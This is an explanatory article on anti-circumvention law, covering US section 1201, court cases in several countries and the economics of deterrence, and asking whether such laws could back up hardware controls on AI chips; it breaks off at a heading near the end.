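# Laws against circumvention as a backstop for breakable hardware restrictions

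## Why does a breakable lock need a law behind it?

A technical measure is a feature of hardware or software that restricts what a device or its user can do. Examples include encryption on a film disc, a game console's check that blocks software its maker has not approved, and the seal on a lorry's driving-time recorder. Circumvention means bypassing, disabling or removing such a measure without permission. Since the 1990s many countries have passed anti-circumvention laws, which punish circumvention, or the trade in tools for it, whether or not any further harm follows. Laws that serve a similar purpose for other goods include export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries or users, and bans on tampering with odometers and emissions controls.

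Legislators turned to laws against circumvention because skilled people keep defeating technical restrictions. How much protection these laws add depends heavily on who wants to break the restriction. This now matters well beyond copyright, because some proposals for governing AI would build controls into chips, and the party with the most reason to break those controls may be a government.

### Why possession matters

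A film studio that sells encrypted discs must also give every customer the decryption key, hidden somewhere in the product, because a player that cannot decrypt a disc cannot show the film. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, written in about 2000, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that the owner of a computer can use debugging tools to work out how a protected program functions and switch off the protective code. The manufacturer can only make this harder. In his view, almost any measure stops the average user, but none stops an expert. He hoped secure hardware would provide a delay of a few years.

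At least one device, Microsoft's Xbox One console, held out much longer. It lasted over a decade, until the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed in early 2026 that two precisely timed disturbances of the processor's supply voltage could make it run unapproved software. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with an update because the attack targets start-up code that is fixed in the silicon, according to a news report quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026).

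The processors in data centres have a comparable weakness. Many contain a trusted execution environment, a walled-off area meant to keep programs and data secret even from the people who run the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated current Intel and AMD versions by observing the traffic between processor and memory. Their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. Both companies consider such physical attacks out of scope. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, states the underlying assumption that whoever hosts the machine will not attack the chip.

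The usual way to protect a breakable lock is to keep the machine in a guarded building. These attacks require physical access, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out, so a machine in a cloud provider's data centre is safer from them than one in a stranger's basement. Chuang and colleagues note that some users of the technology have since moved towards location verification, which checks where a chip physically is. But guards don't help when the data centre's owner is the one trying to break the lock, because the building's security then protects the attacker.

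### One break, many users

Finding a flaw and exploiting it on a large scale are separate jobs, and different people often do them. An expert finds the flaw, someone else packages the exploit as a program or a plug-in part, and people with no particular skill then use it. Schneier, in *Class Breaks*, gives the example of door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock has to be picked separately. With an electronic hotel lock, one design flaw may let an attacker make a key card for every door, and publishing the software lets anyone else do the same.

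In the early 2000s, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues), described the same problem for films and music and called it "break once, break everywhere". Its model case was the encryption on DVDs. DeCSS, the program that defeated it, spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such a program. The Xbox One break looks like the opposite case so far. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes it as complex, limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use, so it does little for an owner who only wants free games.

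A measure's value therefore depends on how well breaks and copies circulate. Biddle and colleagues reasoned that if copies reached every interested person instantly, even sophisticated protection would be useless, whereas among isolated circles of friends even weak protection would work well. Lawyers also succeeded by limiting circulation. Early music sites ran on central servers, and most shut down after copyright holders sent threatening letters. Napster let users swap files directly but kept a central index, and it lost its audience as court orders shrank the index.

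Biddle and colleagues were writing about mass-market goods and expressly set aside military and industrial secrets. That limit matters a good deal for chips, because a government that wants to unlock its own stock of restricted hardware doesn't need the method to circulate publicly. One laboratory could find a way to break the lock, and the government's technicians could repeat it on each machine without publishing it.

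### Four things a law can punish

A legislature can back up a lock by regulating the act of circumvention, the tools used for it, published information about how to do it, or the use or movement of the restricted goods.

The act of circumvention is the most natural target for a law, but it is also the hardest to detect, because it happens at home or in a workshop, usually on a device the person owns. Tools are easier to find because sellers have to advertise them. Section 1201 of the US copyright code covers both the act and trafficking, which means making, importing, selling or offering tools or services designed for circumvention. This produces some odd results when the law treats the two differently. The legal scholar Wendy Seltzer gives the example of a 2010 exemption for "jailbreaking" smartphones, which means removing restrictions on the software they can run. The exemption excused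 owners who jailbroke their phones but did not permit anyone else to offer them a tool or service, so in practice it was most useful to people who could do the job unaided.

Information is even harder to hold back. A decryption key is a short string of characters that people can copy for free, and Seltzer observes that attempts to suppress published keys and code have often prompted people to spread them more widely, with some glee. She thinks the law constrains industrial producers but does little to restrain "pirates".

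Laws are easier to enforce on physical goods, because a smuggler needs a shipper, a warehouse and a buyer, and customs officers can open a crate. Biddle and colleagues similarly observed that when most valuable things were physical, police and courts could stop copying once it reached any scale. Laws that back up hardware locks include penalties for diversion, which is moving controlled goods to a destination or user other than the authorised one. These penalties apply whether or not anybody has broken a lock, so a prosecutor can prove the case from shipping records without knowing what happened inside the device.

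### When the threat of punishment works

Deterrence is the prevention of an act because the person expects its cost, including punishment, to exceed its benefit. In the simplest version, a person circumvents if

*B* > *c* + *pF*

where *B* is the benefit, *c* the technical cost in money, skill and time, *p* the chance of punishment, and *F* the size of the punishment expressed in money.

This reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974) treats an offence as an ordinary choice under uncertainty. The offender's expected utility is *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *p* is the probability of punishment, *Y* the offender's gain, *f* the punishment and *U* the value the person places on income. For somebody indifferent to risk, *U*(*Y*) is *Y*, and the expression becomes *Y* − *pf*. Replacing *Y* with *B* − *c* and requiring the total to be above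 zero gives the inequality *B* − *c* > *pf*. Becker's *Y* includes psychological income as well as money, which matters for hobbyists because some of them, as Schneier remarks, find a harder lock more enticing.

In an invented example, twenty sellers offer modchips, small circuits that defeat a game console's checks on which software may run. Each seller sells 5,000 a year at $60 each, and each buyer saves $200 on games.

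| Who decides | *B* | *c* | *p* | *F* | *c* + *pF* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who can buy a modchip | 200 | 60 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 60.50 | Circumvents |
| Seller within reach of the courts | 300,000 | 50,000 | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 350,000 | Stays out |
| Seller in a country that ignores the trade | 300,000 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | Sells |
| User with nowhere to buy | 200 | 900 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 900.50 | Gives up |

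The threat of punishment costs the user fifty cents, too little to notice, but it costs the local seller $300,000, enough to make the business unprofitable. If all twenty sellers leave the market, the user's technical cost rises from the price of a chip to the price of equipment and weeks of work, and the user gives up too, even though the legal threat to users has not changed. The weak point is the seller abroad, who can supply the whole market by post. A free program on the internet would be worse, since it would reduce *c* to almost nothing.

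To deter users directly, the authorities would have to raise the expected punishment above $140. If the probability of punishment, *p*, stayed the same, the penalty for playing copied games would have to exceed $1.4 million, which no court is likely to impose. If the penalty, *F*, stayed the same, *p* would have to exceed 2.8%, so the authorities would have to punish about 2,800 out of 100,000 users instead of the current ten. Prosecuting 30% of sellers, by comparison, takes six cases.

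In theory, doubling the chance of conviction, *p*, deters a person who is indifferent to risk as much as doubling the penalty, *F*. Becker shows that a cautious person responds more to a bigger penalty, while a person who enjoys a gamble responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Raising *p* also costs more, because it takes police, judges and juries, while a legislature can raise a fine with a vote. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in Becker's model would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily.

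One obstacle is that offenders can't pay a fine larger than what they own. If the local seller owns only $400,000, the expected punishment drops from $300,000 to $120,000 and the trade becomes profitable again, however large the statutory fine is. Prison sentences partly solve this problem, but at public expense.

Evidence from ordinary crime also weighs against relying on rare, heavy penalties. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, while in a randomised trial people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when threatened with imminent jail, even for a short stay. Chalfin and McCrary's review of the economics literature, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), similarly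 found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research arm, the NIJ, attributes this partly to criminals knowing little about the penalties for particular crimes. That explanation applies less to a chip distributor with an export lawyer than to a teenager tampering with a device.

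None of this research was about circumvention, and some specialists doubt that it settles the matter even for burglary. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) object that researchers usually study the certainty of punishment by itself, although every punishment also has some severity and speed, and the three interact. They suggest that severity may add very little when certainty is low. The console user in the example is roughly in that position, and a tenfold increase in the fine would add $4.50 to the expected cost.

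### Individuals, firms and states

Individuals have only their own time, skill and modest equipment, but the work on server chips suggests that can be enough to break a lock. The authorities where they live can fine or imprison them, and a company they have harmed can often sue. Their numbers and obscurity protect them, since Schneier's average user leaves little trail and does too little damage individually to justify a prosecutor's time.

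Firms can hire engineers and buy hardware in bulk, but they also have premises, bank accounts, licences and managers who could lose their careers. Any country in which they do business can fine them, exclude them or prosecute their staff. Biddle and colleagues thought file-sharing machines on corporate networks were easy to remove because corporations generally respect intellectual property law, dislike lawsuits and have somebody in charge who can order the removal. A shell company that exists for one shipment and owns nothing is about as hard to deter as an individual with no money.

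A state trying to break a lock can give a laboratory years, a large budget and as many chips as it needs to destroy. It can order its companies to help and make their work legal at home. Foreign courts can't reach most of its property abroad, so in practice other states have to punish it, through sanctions, trade restrictions or an end to some form of cooperation. The inequality still applies, but *p* becomes the chance that another government detects the act, attributes it correctly and decides to respond, and *F* becomes the loss that response causes. Even if everyone knows what happened, *pF* may be small because the other government has its own reasons not to respond.

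Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules, try cases and enforce the results. A legislature can write a law that covers conduct abroad, as the United States does for some goods that contain American technology. But American police cannot arrest anyone in another country without that country's consent. A ban can therefore apply in full to an overseas seller and still leave *p* close to zero.

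Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment, usually under a treaty. Treaties commonly require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a country with no anti-circumvention law can be a safe place to sell circumvention tools from. Many countries also decline to extradite their own citizens. Police in a third country may still arrest an indicted person who travels there.

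Under sovereign immunity, one state's courts generally do not hear claims against another state or seize its property. Many countries make an exception for commercial dealings, so a government may well be sued abroad for refusing to pay for a shipment of chips, but probably not for taking the same chips apart in a military laboratory. Even if a claimant wins, separate and stricter rules limit which assets a court may seize, and embassies and military property are normally exempt. Officials often have their own immunity for what they do on the state's behalf, and those without it can stay in their own country, where a foreign court has difficulty reaching them.

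## What does section 1201 of the US copyright code forbid?

Section 1201 bans both circumvention and trafficking. Congress enacted it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), partly to carry out two 1996 treaties. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* reproduces the section's text, along with the civil remedies in section 1203 and the criminal penalties in section 1204.

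### Access controls and copy controls

The statute distinguishes measures that control access to a work from measures that protect the copyright owner's rights, chiefly the right to make copies. It bans tools for defeating either kind, but it bans the act of circumvention only for access controls.

| Type of measure | Breaking it yourself | Supplying tools or services |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, such as encryption that stops an unlicensed player from opening a disc | Forbidden by (a)(1) | Forbidden by (a)(2) |
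| Copy control, such as a signal that stops a recorder from duplicating a film | Not forbidden | Forbidden by (b)(1) |

Defeating a copy control is therefore not unlawful in itself, although what the person does next may infringe copyright, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* points out. This leaves some room for fair use, which permits certain unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. In practice the room is small, because one measure can control both access and copying. American courts have treated DVD encryption as doing both.

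A product or service counts as a circumvention tool if it meets any one of three tests: its main purpose is circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or its seller markets it for circumvention. An oscilloscope meets none of these tests unless its seller advertises it for breaking into locked consoles. The bans cover parts and services as well as finished devices. Owning a tool is not among the banned acts, though a person who orders one from abroad may count as an importer.

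Section 1201 protects locks that somebody has chosen to install. Apart from a special rule for analogue video recorders, it does not require anyone to build a lock or to make other equipment respond to one.

### Why a broken lock still counts

Section 1201 protects an access control if it "effectively controls access to a work". Under the statute, a measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. "Effectively" therefore refers to how the lock normally works and has little to do with how hard it is to break.

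Defendants have argued several times that section 1201 does not cover weak protection measures. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), film studios sued people who had posted the DVD-decryption program DeCSS. The defence argued that the encryption was too weak to be effective because its key was only 40 bits long. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this, reasoning that a law limited to unbreakable measures would not cover the measures that need legal protection. An appeals court considered free-speech objections and upheld the ruling in 2001.

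By 2004 the keys were all over the internet, which strengthened the argument. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, said that a lock with public keys no longer controlled anything. Judge Susan Illston compared this to saying that a deadbolt is not a lock because burglars can buy skeleton keys, and ordered the company to stop selling the software. RealNetworks lost a similar case in 2009 over RealDVD, a program that copied discs to a hard drive, even though the company had a licence to use the DVD encryption system. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel accepted that a customer's personal backup might well be fair use, but held that this was no defence for the company supplying the tool.

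In 2007, however, the Helsinki District Court acquitted defendants who had published a way around DVD encryption, ruling that the encryption was no longer effective because so many people could defeat it. Finnish law followed a European directive whose definition of "effective" includes achieving the protection objective, wording that the American statute lacks. An appeal court reversed the acquittal the following year.

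The American reading is the useful one for a law meant as a backstop. If legal protection ended when the first expert published a way to break a restriction, it would disappear just as ordinary users became able to get around the restriction.

Courts have been stricter about whether a lock actually blocks access to a copyrighted work. Lexmark, a printer maker, put chips in its toner cartridges to exchange a code with the printer, which would not work without the exchange. Static Control sold a chip that imitated the exchange. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to the printer's copyrighted software. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because anyone who bought the printer could read that software straight from its memory. The judges compared the arrangement to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front. The exchange controlled whether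 the printer would print, which was not access to a work.

### What a seller risks

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The court can order the seller to stop, impound or destroy the stock, and make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. The plaintiff may claim its actual losses plus the seller's profits, or choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The court sets statutory damages at $200 to $2,500 for each device, act of circumvention, offer or service.

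A seller of 1,000 circumvention devices at $60 each would take in $60,000. Statutory damages, counted per device, would be between $200,000 (1,000 × $200) and $2.5 million (1,000 × $2,500). If the seller illegally sells another 1,000 within three years of a final judgment, the court can triple the award, to a maximum of $7.5 million. The court can also reduce damages, even to nothing, if the seller proves that it had no reason to know its conduct was unlawful.

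For criminal liability, prosecutors must also show that the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and the maximums double for later offences.

The modchip seller in the earlier invented example would owe at least $1 million for a year's 5,000 sales, the punishment that example assumed. A hobbyist who breaks into a single console, and not for financial gain, faces $200 to $2,500 and no criminal charge. So the statute itself concentrates the punishment on suppliers.

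### Permanent exceptions

Section 1201 makes several exceptions to its ban on circumvention. A person who lawfully uses a program may circumvent its access controls to make other software work with it. Librarians may circumvent them to examine a work and decide whether to acquire it, and users may do so to disable hidden collection of their personal data.

The exceptions for researchers come with conditions. Someone studying encryption must have obtained the copy lawfully, must need to circumvent for the research, and must first have tried in good faith to get permission. A court will also consider whether the researcher has suitable training and told the copyright owner about the findings, and whether publication spread knowledge or helped infringers. Security testing requires the consent of whoever owns or operates the computer. A researcher who has bought a chip can give that consent,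 but one who rents time on it in a data centre needs to ask for it. The exceptions for interoperability, encryption research and security testing also allow people to make the tools they need, within limits.

Subsection (e) is much broader. It exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective, information security and intelligence work by officers and employees of the federal government, a state or a local authority, and by their contractors. An American intelligence agency could therefore pay a company to break the lock on a chip, and the company could build the equipment for it. The exception does not cover foreign governments, but American copyright law generally does not apply to conduct wholly abroad, so a foreign state's laboratory working in its own country would have little need for one.

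### Exemptions that last three years

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of particular classes of works from the ban on circumventing access controls. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, first gathers evidence and makes a recommendation. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of the works over the next three years.

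The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists exemptions from earlier rounds, including those for jailbreaking phones and smart televisions, repairing tractors and medical devices, and good-faith security research. An exemption lapses unless somebody asks to renew it. One exemption allowed disabled players to use alternative controllers with video games. The Register had recommended that Congress make it permanent, but it ended in 2024 because nobody filed a renewal petition, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule (2024).

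No exemption from this process can legalise supplying a circumvention tool. Under subsection (a)(1)(E), an exemption is a defence only against the ban on the act of circumvention. The problem that Seltzer described for phones therefore applies to everything on the list, including tractors.

### The 2024 decision on AI research

Several groups asked in the same round for an exemption to study bias and other harmful outputs in AI systems. They feared that bypassing a provider's safeguards would count as circumvention. The Register recommended against the exemption, mainly because section 1201 did not appear to forbid the research. Her reasoning, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), applies the access test in detail to something other than films and games.

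She considered three kinds of safeguard on generative AI systems that users reach over the internet:

- **Account log-ins.** These are a textbook access control because the user must supply a password or key. Hacking one could violate section 1201. Opening a second account after a ban would not, since most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention.
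- **Rate limits.** A cap on how often a user may send requests does not require the user to apply any information. It requires the user to hold back, so it does not control access in the statutory sense.
- **Guardrails.** Filters and safety training block some outputs, but a nearly unlimited variety of prompts gets through without any key or special process. A prompt written to coax out a forbidden answer goes through the same processing as any other prompt and disables nothing.

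The Register also found that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' practical problem, because companies could still suspend their accounts. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises her on exemptions, agreed that the ban did not reach most of the research. It still supported an exemption, because it thought certain prompts might count as circumvention and believed academics who said the law was discouraging their work. The Register's view that researchers probably did not need protection offers them some reassurance, but it does not bind a court.

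In the round now under way, the Register received 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). That exemption drew enough opposition that its supporters must make their case again. The office has grouped the new and contested requests into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents have until February 2027, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would reorganise the office. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, attacked the bill, arguing that it does far more than the technical tidying its sponsors described.

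### Does anyone have to infringe copyright?

Appeals courts disagree about whether breaking an access control is unlawful when it has nothing to do with copyright infringement. The disagreement began with Chamberlain's lawsuit against Skylink over garage door openers. Chamberlain made openers whose software accepted a radio code that changed with each use, and Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the doors without following that system. Chamberlain said Skylink was trafficking in a tool for accessing its copyrighted software.

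The Federal Circuit, which specialises in patent appeals, ruled for Skylink in 2004. It held that a plaintiff must show a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and copyright infringement, and opening a garage door does not infringe copyright. The court relied partly on subsection (c)(1), which leaves fair use and other copyright defences intact. It also worried that Chamberlain's reading would let any manufacturer put one copyrighted sentence in a product, wrap it in trivial encryption and then stop customers from using rival accessories. In *Lexmark*, decided the same year, a Sixth Circuit judge raised a similar concern in a separate opinion, although the majority based its decision on the fact that anyone who bought the printer could read its program without bypassing the lock.

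In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected the Federal Circuit's requirement. MDY sold about 120,000 licences for Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software called Warden to detect and block such programs, but Glider evaded it. The court found that Glider's users broke the game's terms without infringing copyright. MDY was still liable under the access-control tool ban, because Warden controlled access to the live game world that Blizzard's servers generated. Warden did not control access to the game's code, which players already had on their hard drives.

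The text favours the Ninth Circuit's reading. Subsection (b) refers to measures that protect "a right of a copyright owner", while subsection (a) refers only to access to a protected work, and a person can decrypt a disc and watch it without infringing copyright. The exemption process also supports this reading, since lawful users would hardly need exemptions from a ban that covered only infringers. But the Federal Circuit's worry about manufacturers was reasonable, as the years of petitions over tractors and 3D printers show. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, so the answer depends on where the plaintiff sues.

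### A chip lock that protects a policy

A restriction on an AI chip would enforce a security policy, such as a limit on which countries the chip may operate in or how many chips a user may link together. Section 1201 could help only if the restriction also controlled access to a copyrighted work. Whether it did would depend on design details that may have no bearing on security.

Suppose the chip's firmware, the built-in software it needs to run, stays encrypted until the maker's server has checked the chip's location and sent a licence. Firmware is a computer program, which copyright can protect, and the licence is information that somebody must apply to gain access to it. A person who forges the licence looks very much like a circumventor. Warden did a similar job in *MDY*, checking what was running on a distant machine before letting it connect. Under that decision, a company selling the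 forging tool would probably be liable in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Nvidia and AMD have their headquarters. Under *Chamberlain*, the chip maker would also need to show a link to copyright infringement. An owner who bought the chip with the right to run its firmware might not infringe copyright by running it in the wrong country.

Suppose the chip's circuits cap the speed of its connections to other chips. Someone who removes the cap gets faster hardware but no access to any work that was previously out of reach. *Lexmark* and the Register's treatment of rate limits suggest that this is no violation. The same goes for defeating a seal that only shows tampering, or a timing check that only reports where the chip is. A lock on the numerical parameters of an AI model stored on the chip would be a harder case because, as the U.S. Copyright Office noted, nobody has conclusively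 determined whether copyright protects such models. A designer could place a scrap of copyrighted code behind the speed cap, but the Federal Circuit refused to reward that tactic.

Even where section 1201 applied, the power to permit circumvention would lie with the wrong party, the copyright owner, which for firmware is normally the chip maker. A maker that quietly helped a favoured customer unlock its chips might violate export controls but would not violate section 1201.

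The buyer of an unlocked chip might also escape liability. In *MGE v. GE* (2010), technicians had used service software after somebody disabled its check for a hardware key. The Fifth Circuit held that using software whose protection is already gone is not circumvention. A data centre that bought chips that someone else had unlocked could make the same argument.

The penalties are also small relative to the value of AI chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 1,000 chips are worth $30 million. A dealer who unlocked them all would face at most $2.5 million in statutory damages for a first violation, about 8% of the chips' value. The maker could get more only by proving larger losses or recovering the dealer's profits. A legislature that wanted this kind of protection for chips would do better to write a separate ban that named the restricted function, made unlocking depend on the regulator's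 permission, and set penalties by the value of the hardware.

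## How did bans on circumvention spread to other countries?

Bans on circumvention spread first through a 1996 treaty that required its members to give technical measures some legal protection. Its terms were loose enough for almost any government to accept. The United States then wrote much stricter rules, modelled on section 1201, into its trade agreements.

### What the 1996 treaty requires

The WIPO Copyright Treaty comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Article 11 requires "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against the circumvention of effective technical measures (WIPO, 1996). The article covers measures that authors use in connection with their copyright and that restrict acts neither the author nor the law permits.

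The treaty defines neither "adequate" nor "effective". In a 2010 book chapter, *The Case for Flexibility in Implementing the WIPO Internet Treaties*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist reasons that the treaty can't require perfection, since people can defeat any technical measure. The law has to offer protection that a reasonable person would regard as effective, and a plainly useless lock probably doesn't qualify for that protection. Each state can choose its own penalties and exceptions.

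Lawyers disagree about whether a state must also ban circumvention for lawful purposes. Read literally, Article 11 covers only measures that restrict acts copyright law already controls, so a state could let people break a lock to make a permitted copy. Others read it as giving copyright owners a separate right to control access. American appeals courts later split over much the same question in *Chamberlain* and *MDY*.

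Commentators also disagree about whether the treaty requires countries to ban circumvention tools. In February 1996 the United States proposed a ban on devices and services whose primary purpose or effect was circumvention. Singapore objected that such a ban would harm industry, and Thailand compared it to earlier attempts to ban video recorders. At the final conference that December, delegates unanimously adopted wording based on a South African alternative, which mentioned only circumvention, not devices or services. Geist concludes that the treaty does not require a ban on trafficking in tools. Mihály Ficsor, the conference's secretary, maintains that it does. The lawyer Barry Sookman sided with Ficsor in *Dr Ficsor is right Prof Geist is wrong* (2009), arguing that the rejection of one proposed wording doesn't prove that a state can leave tools unregulated.

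The drafting history favours Geist, but the practical argument favours Ficsor, since a law that left the tool trade alone would protect very little.

WIPO (2025) counted 118 parties to the WIPO Copyright Treaty in January 2025. The Bahamas has since joined, according to the *WIPO Copyright Treaty* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, which brings the total to 119. China, Russia and North Korea are parties. South Africa, whose proposal helped shape the treaty, signed it in 1997 but never ratified it.

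### Europe and the proportionality test

The European Union's 2001 copyright directive bans trafficking in circumvention tools. It also bans the act of circumventing either access controls or copy controls, while section 1201 bans the act only for access controls. Only two of the fifteen member states, Greece and Denmark, passed the necessary legislation by the December 2002 deadline, according to *Circumvention Prohibitions Reconsidered*, by the campaign group IP Justice.

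The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set limits on the directive in *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014). Nintendo's consoles checked each game for a code and would not run anything without it. PC Box, an Italian company, sold equipment that defeated the check. According to the CJEU's press release, Nintendo argued that the equipment was mainly for circumvention, while PC Box replied that Nintendo was blocking independent software for playing films and music.

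The court accepted that the directive could protect a system split between the game and the console. But the directive protects only measures meant to stop acts that need the copyright owner's permission, and the protection must be proportionate. A national court must therefore consider whether another measure would have interfered less with legitimate activities while giving comparable protection. It compares the cost, practicality and effectiveness of the alternatives, though no alternative has to be perfect. It should also examine how often customers use the disputed devices to infringe copyright and how often for other purposes.

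The legal scholar Marcella Favale called these "tough conditions" in the subtitle of *A Wii too stretched* (2015). The industry group Video Games Europe was confident in *CJEU Ruling in Nintendo v PC Box case* that Nintendo would meet them, and in 2015 the Milan court that had referred the case ruled for Nintendo. Under the test, however, a manufacturer risks losing legal protection for a lock that blocks far more than copying, which gives European defendants an argument that section 1201 does not offer.

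### Australia changes its law

Australia's first anti-circumvention law, in force from 2001, banned supplying circumvention tools but not using them. It protected only measures designed to "prevent or inhibit" copyright infringement. Sony's PlayStation checked game discs for a code that ordinary disc burners could not copy. Eddy Stevens, in Sydney, sold and fitted modchips that bypassed the check.

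In *Stevens v Sony* (2005), the High Court ruled unanimously for Stevens. Sony's check stopped copied discs from playing, but it did not stop anyone from making the copies. Sony argued that the check discouraged copying by making copies useless, but the judges held that discouragement was not enough. They also rejected Sony's argument that the console made an unlawful copy in its memory whenever somebody played a pirated game, because the memory held too little of the game at any one time. They were wary of a broader definition partly because the check also stopped people from playing genuine discs they had bought abroad.

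The victory had little lasting effect. Australia had signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2004 that required a ban on circumventing access controls. Parliament changed the law from January 2007, and the new definition covers measures that control access, as Sony's check did. Parliament kept two limits, so the law does not protect locks that stop people from playing genuine foreign films and games, or locks that tie a machine's owner to particular spare parts or repair services. American courts had to settle the question of parts for themselves, in cases about printer cartridges and garage door openers.

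### Canada and the C$12 million shop

Canada took longer to ban circumvention. A 2005 bill included anti-circumvention rules that differed in scope from the American ones, and the US Trade Representative denounced it as a breach of the WIPO treaties, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Slouching Toward WIPO* (2006). That bill and two later ones failed. Geist thought the rules in the 2010 bill were even stricter than the American ones and that the government had designed them to win American approval. Parliament enacted largely the same rules in 2012, and Canada joined the treaties in 2014.

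In 2017, the Federal Court decided *Nintendo v. King*, the first major test of Canada's ban on circumvention. An Ontario company had sold modchips and devices for playing copied games on Nintendo consoles. The court held that even the shape of Nintendo's game cartridges was a protected technical measure, because it helped ensure that only genuine games fitted the console. The seller argued that customers could use the devices to run homemade software, but the court found that developers had other ways to run it.

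Nintendo chose statutory damages, and the judge multiplied the maximum of C$20,000 by the 585 games whose protection the devices could defeat. That came to C$11.7 million, and he added C$1 million in punitive damages. Damages under Section 1201 depend on the number of devices or acts instead, so at the maximum of US$2,500 each, a seller would have to supply 4,680 devices to owe US$11.7 million. The Canadian formula can ruin a small shop even if it sold very few devices. Lavery's *Bill C-244*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the award also had a chilling effect on repair businesses, which had nothing to do with game piracy.

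| Law | Breaking a lock yourself | Supplying tools | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2001 directive | Forbidden for access and copy controls | Forbidden | Protection must be proportionate |
| Australia, 2001–2006 | Not forbidden | Forbidden | The lock had to prevent or inhibit infringement |
| Australia, since 2007 | Forbidden for access controls | Forbidden | No protection for some region and spare-part locks |
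| Canada, since 2012 | Forbidden for access controls | Forbidden | No statutory damages against people who circumvent for private purposes |

### What the trade agreements added

The United States put anti-circumvention clauses into a trade agreement with Jordan in 2000 and later into agreements with Singapore, Australia, Morocco, South Korea and other countries. Singapore and South Korea had both opposed the proposed tool ban in 1996, but each accepted one in bilateral negotiations with the United States.

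These clauses are far more detailed than Article 11. Australia's agreement required bans on both the act and the tools, reproduced the three tests for a circumvention tool from section 1201, and limited the exceptions Parliament could create. It also required Australia to make circumvention an offence independent of copyright infringement, a rule that American judges could still dispute. A few months after the two governments signed the agreement, the Federal Circuit in *Chamberlain* read section 1201 in nearly the opposite way.

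In return, partners gained better access to the American market. Australia got immediate duty-free entry for most of its manufactured goods and quotas for beef and dairy that grew over time, but nothing extra for sugar. The copyright rules were part of the same deal, so a parliament that disliked them had to weigh them against exporters' interests.

Trade agreements are also easier to enforce than the WIPO treaty. The treaty has no article on settling disputes, and a member can leave on one year's notice. It obliges members to follow Articles 1 to 21 of the older Berne Convention on copyright, but not Article 33, which covers taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. Under the trade agreements, a government can take its partner to an arbitration panel and withdraw trade concessions if the partner loses and refuses to comply. Australia's agreement also lets the losing side pay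 an annual sum to keep those concessions.

No panel appears to have ruled on an anti-circumvention clause, so most of the pressure has come by other means. An agreement normally takes effect only after the US president determines that the partner has made the legal changes due by then. The US Trade Representative also publishes an annual watch list of countries whose intellectual property protection it considers weak, and it can follow up with an investigation and tariffs.

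The Trans-Pacific Partnership offers a rough test of how much the rules depended on American pressure. The United States and eleven other countries signed the agreement in 2016, and it included a detailed anti-circumvention article. After the United States withdrew in 2017, the other eleven kept most of the agreement but suspended that article.

### Enacting a law without enforcing it

A government can satisfy the text of a treaty without prosecuting many people. China banned making, importing and supplying circumvention tools in regulations of 2006 and joined the WIPO treaty in 2007. But when Nintendo asked the US government for help in 2010, it called China the hub of production for counterfeits of its products and complained that more and more Chinese websites were selling game-copying devices. China did not add circumvention to its main criminal copyright offence until 2021. Greece had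 one of the EU's first laws under the 2001 directive, but spent much of the 2010s on the American watch list because of weak copyright enforcement.

Governments have more incentive to pass a ban on circumvention than to enforce it. A new law brings an immediate trade benefit, and foreign officials can easily check its wording. Enforcement takes police and court time every year, often for the benefit of foreign companies, and is hard for outsiders to measure. An unenforced ban does little to deter overseas modchip sellers.

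### Canada loosens its rules

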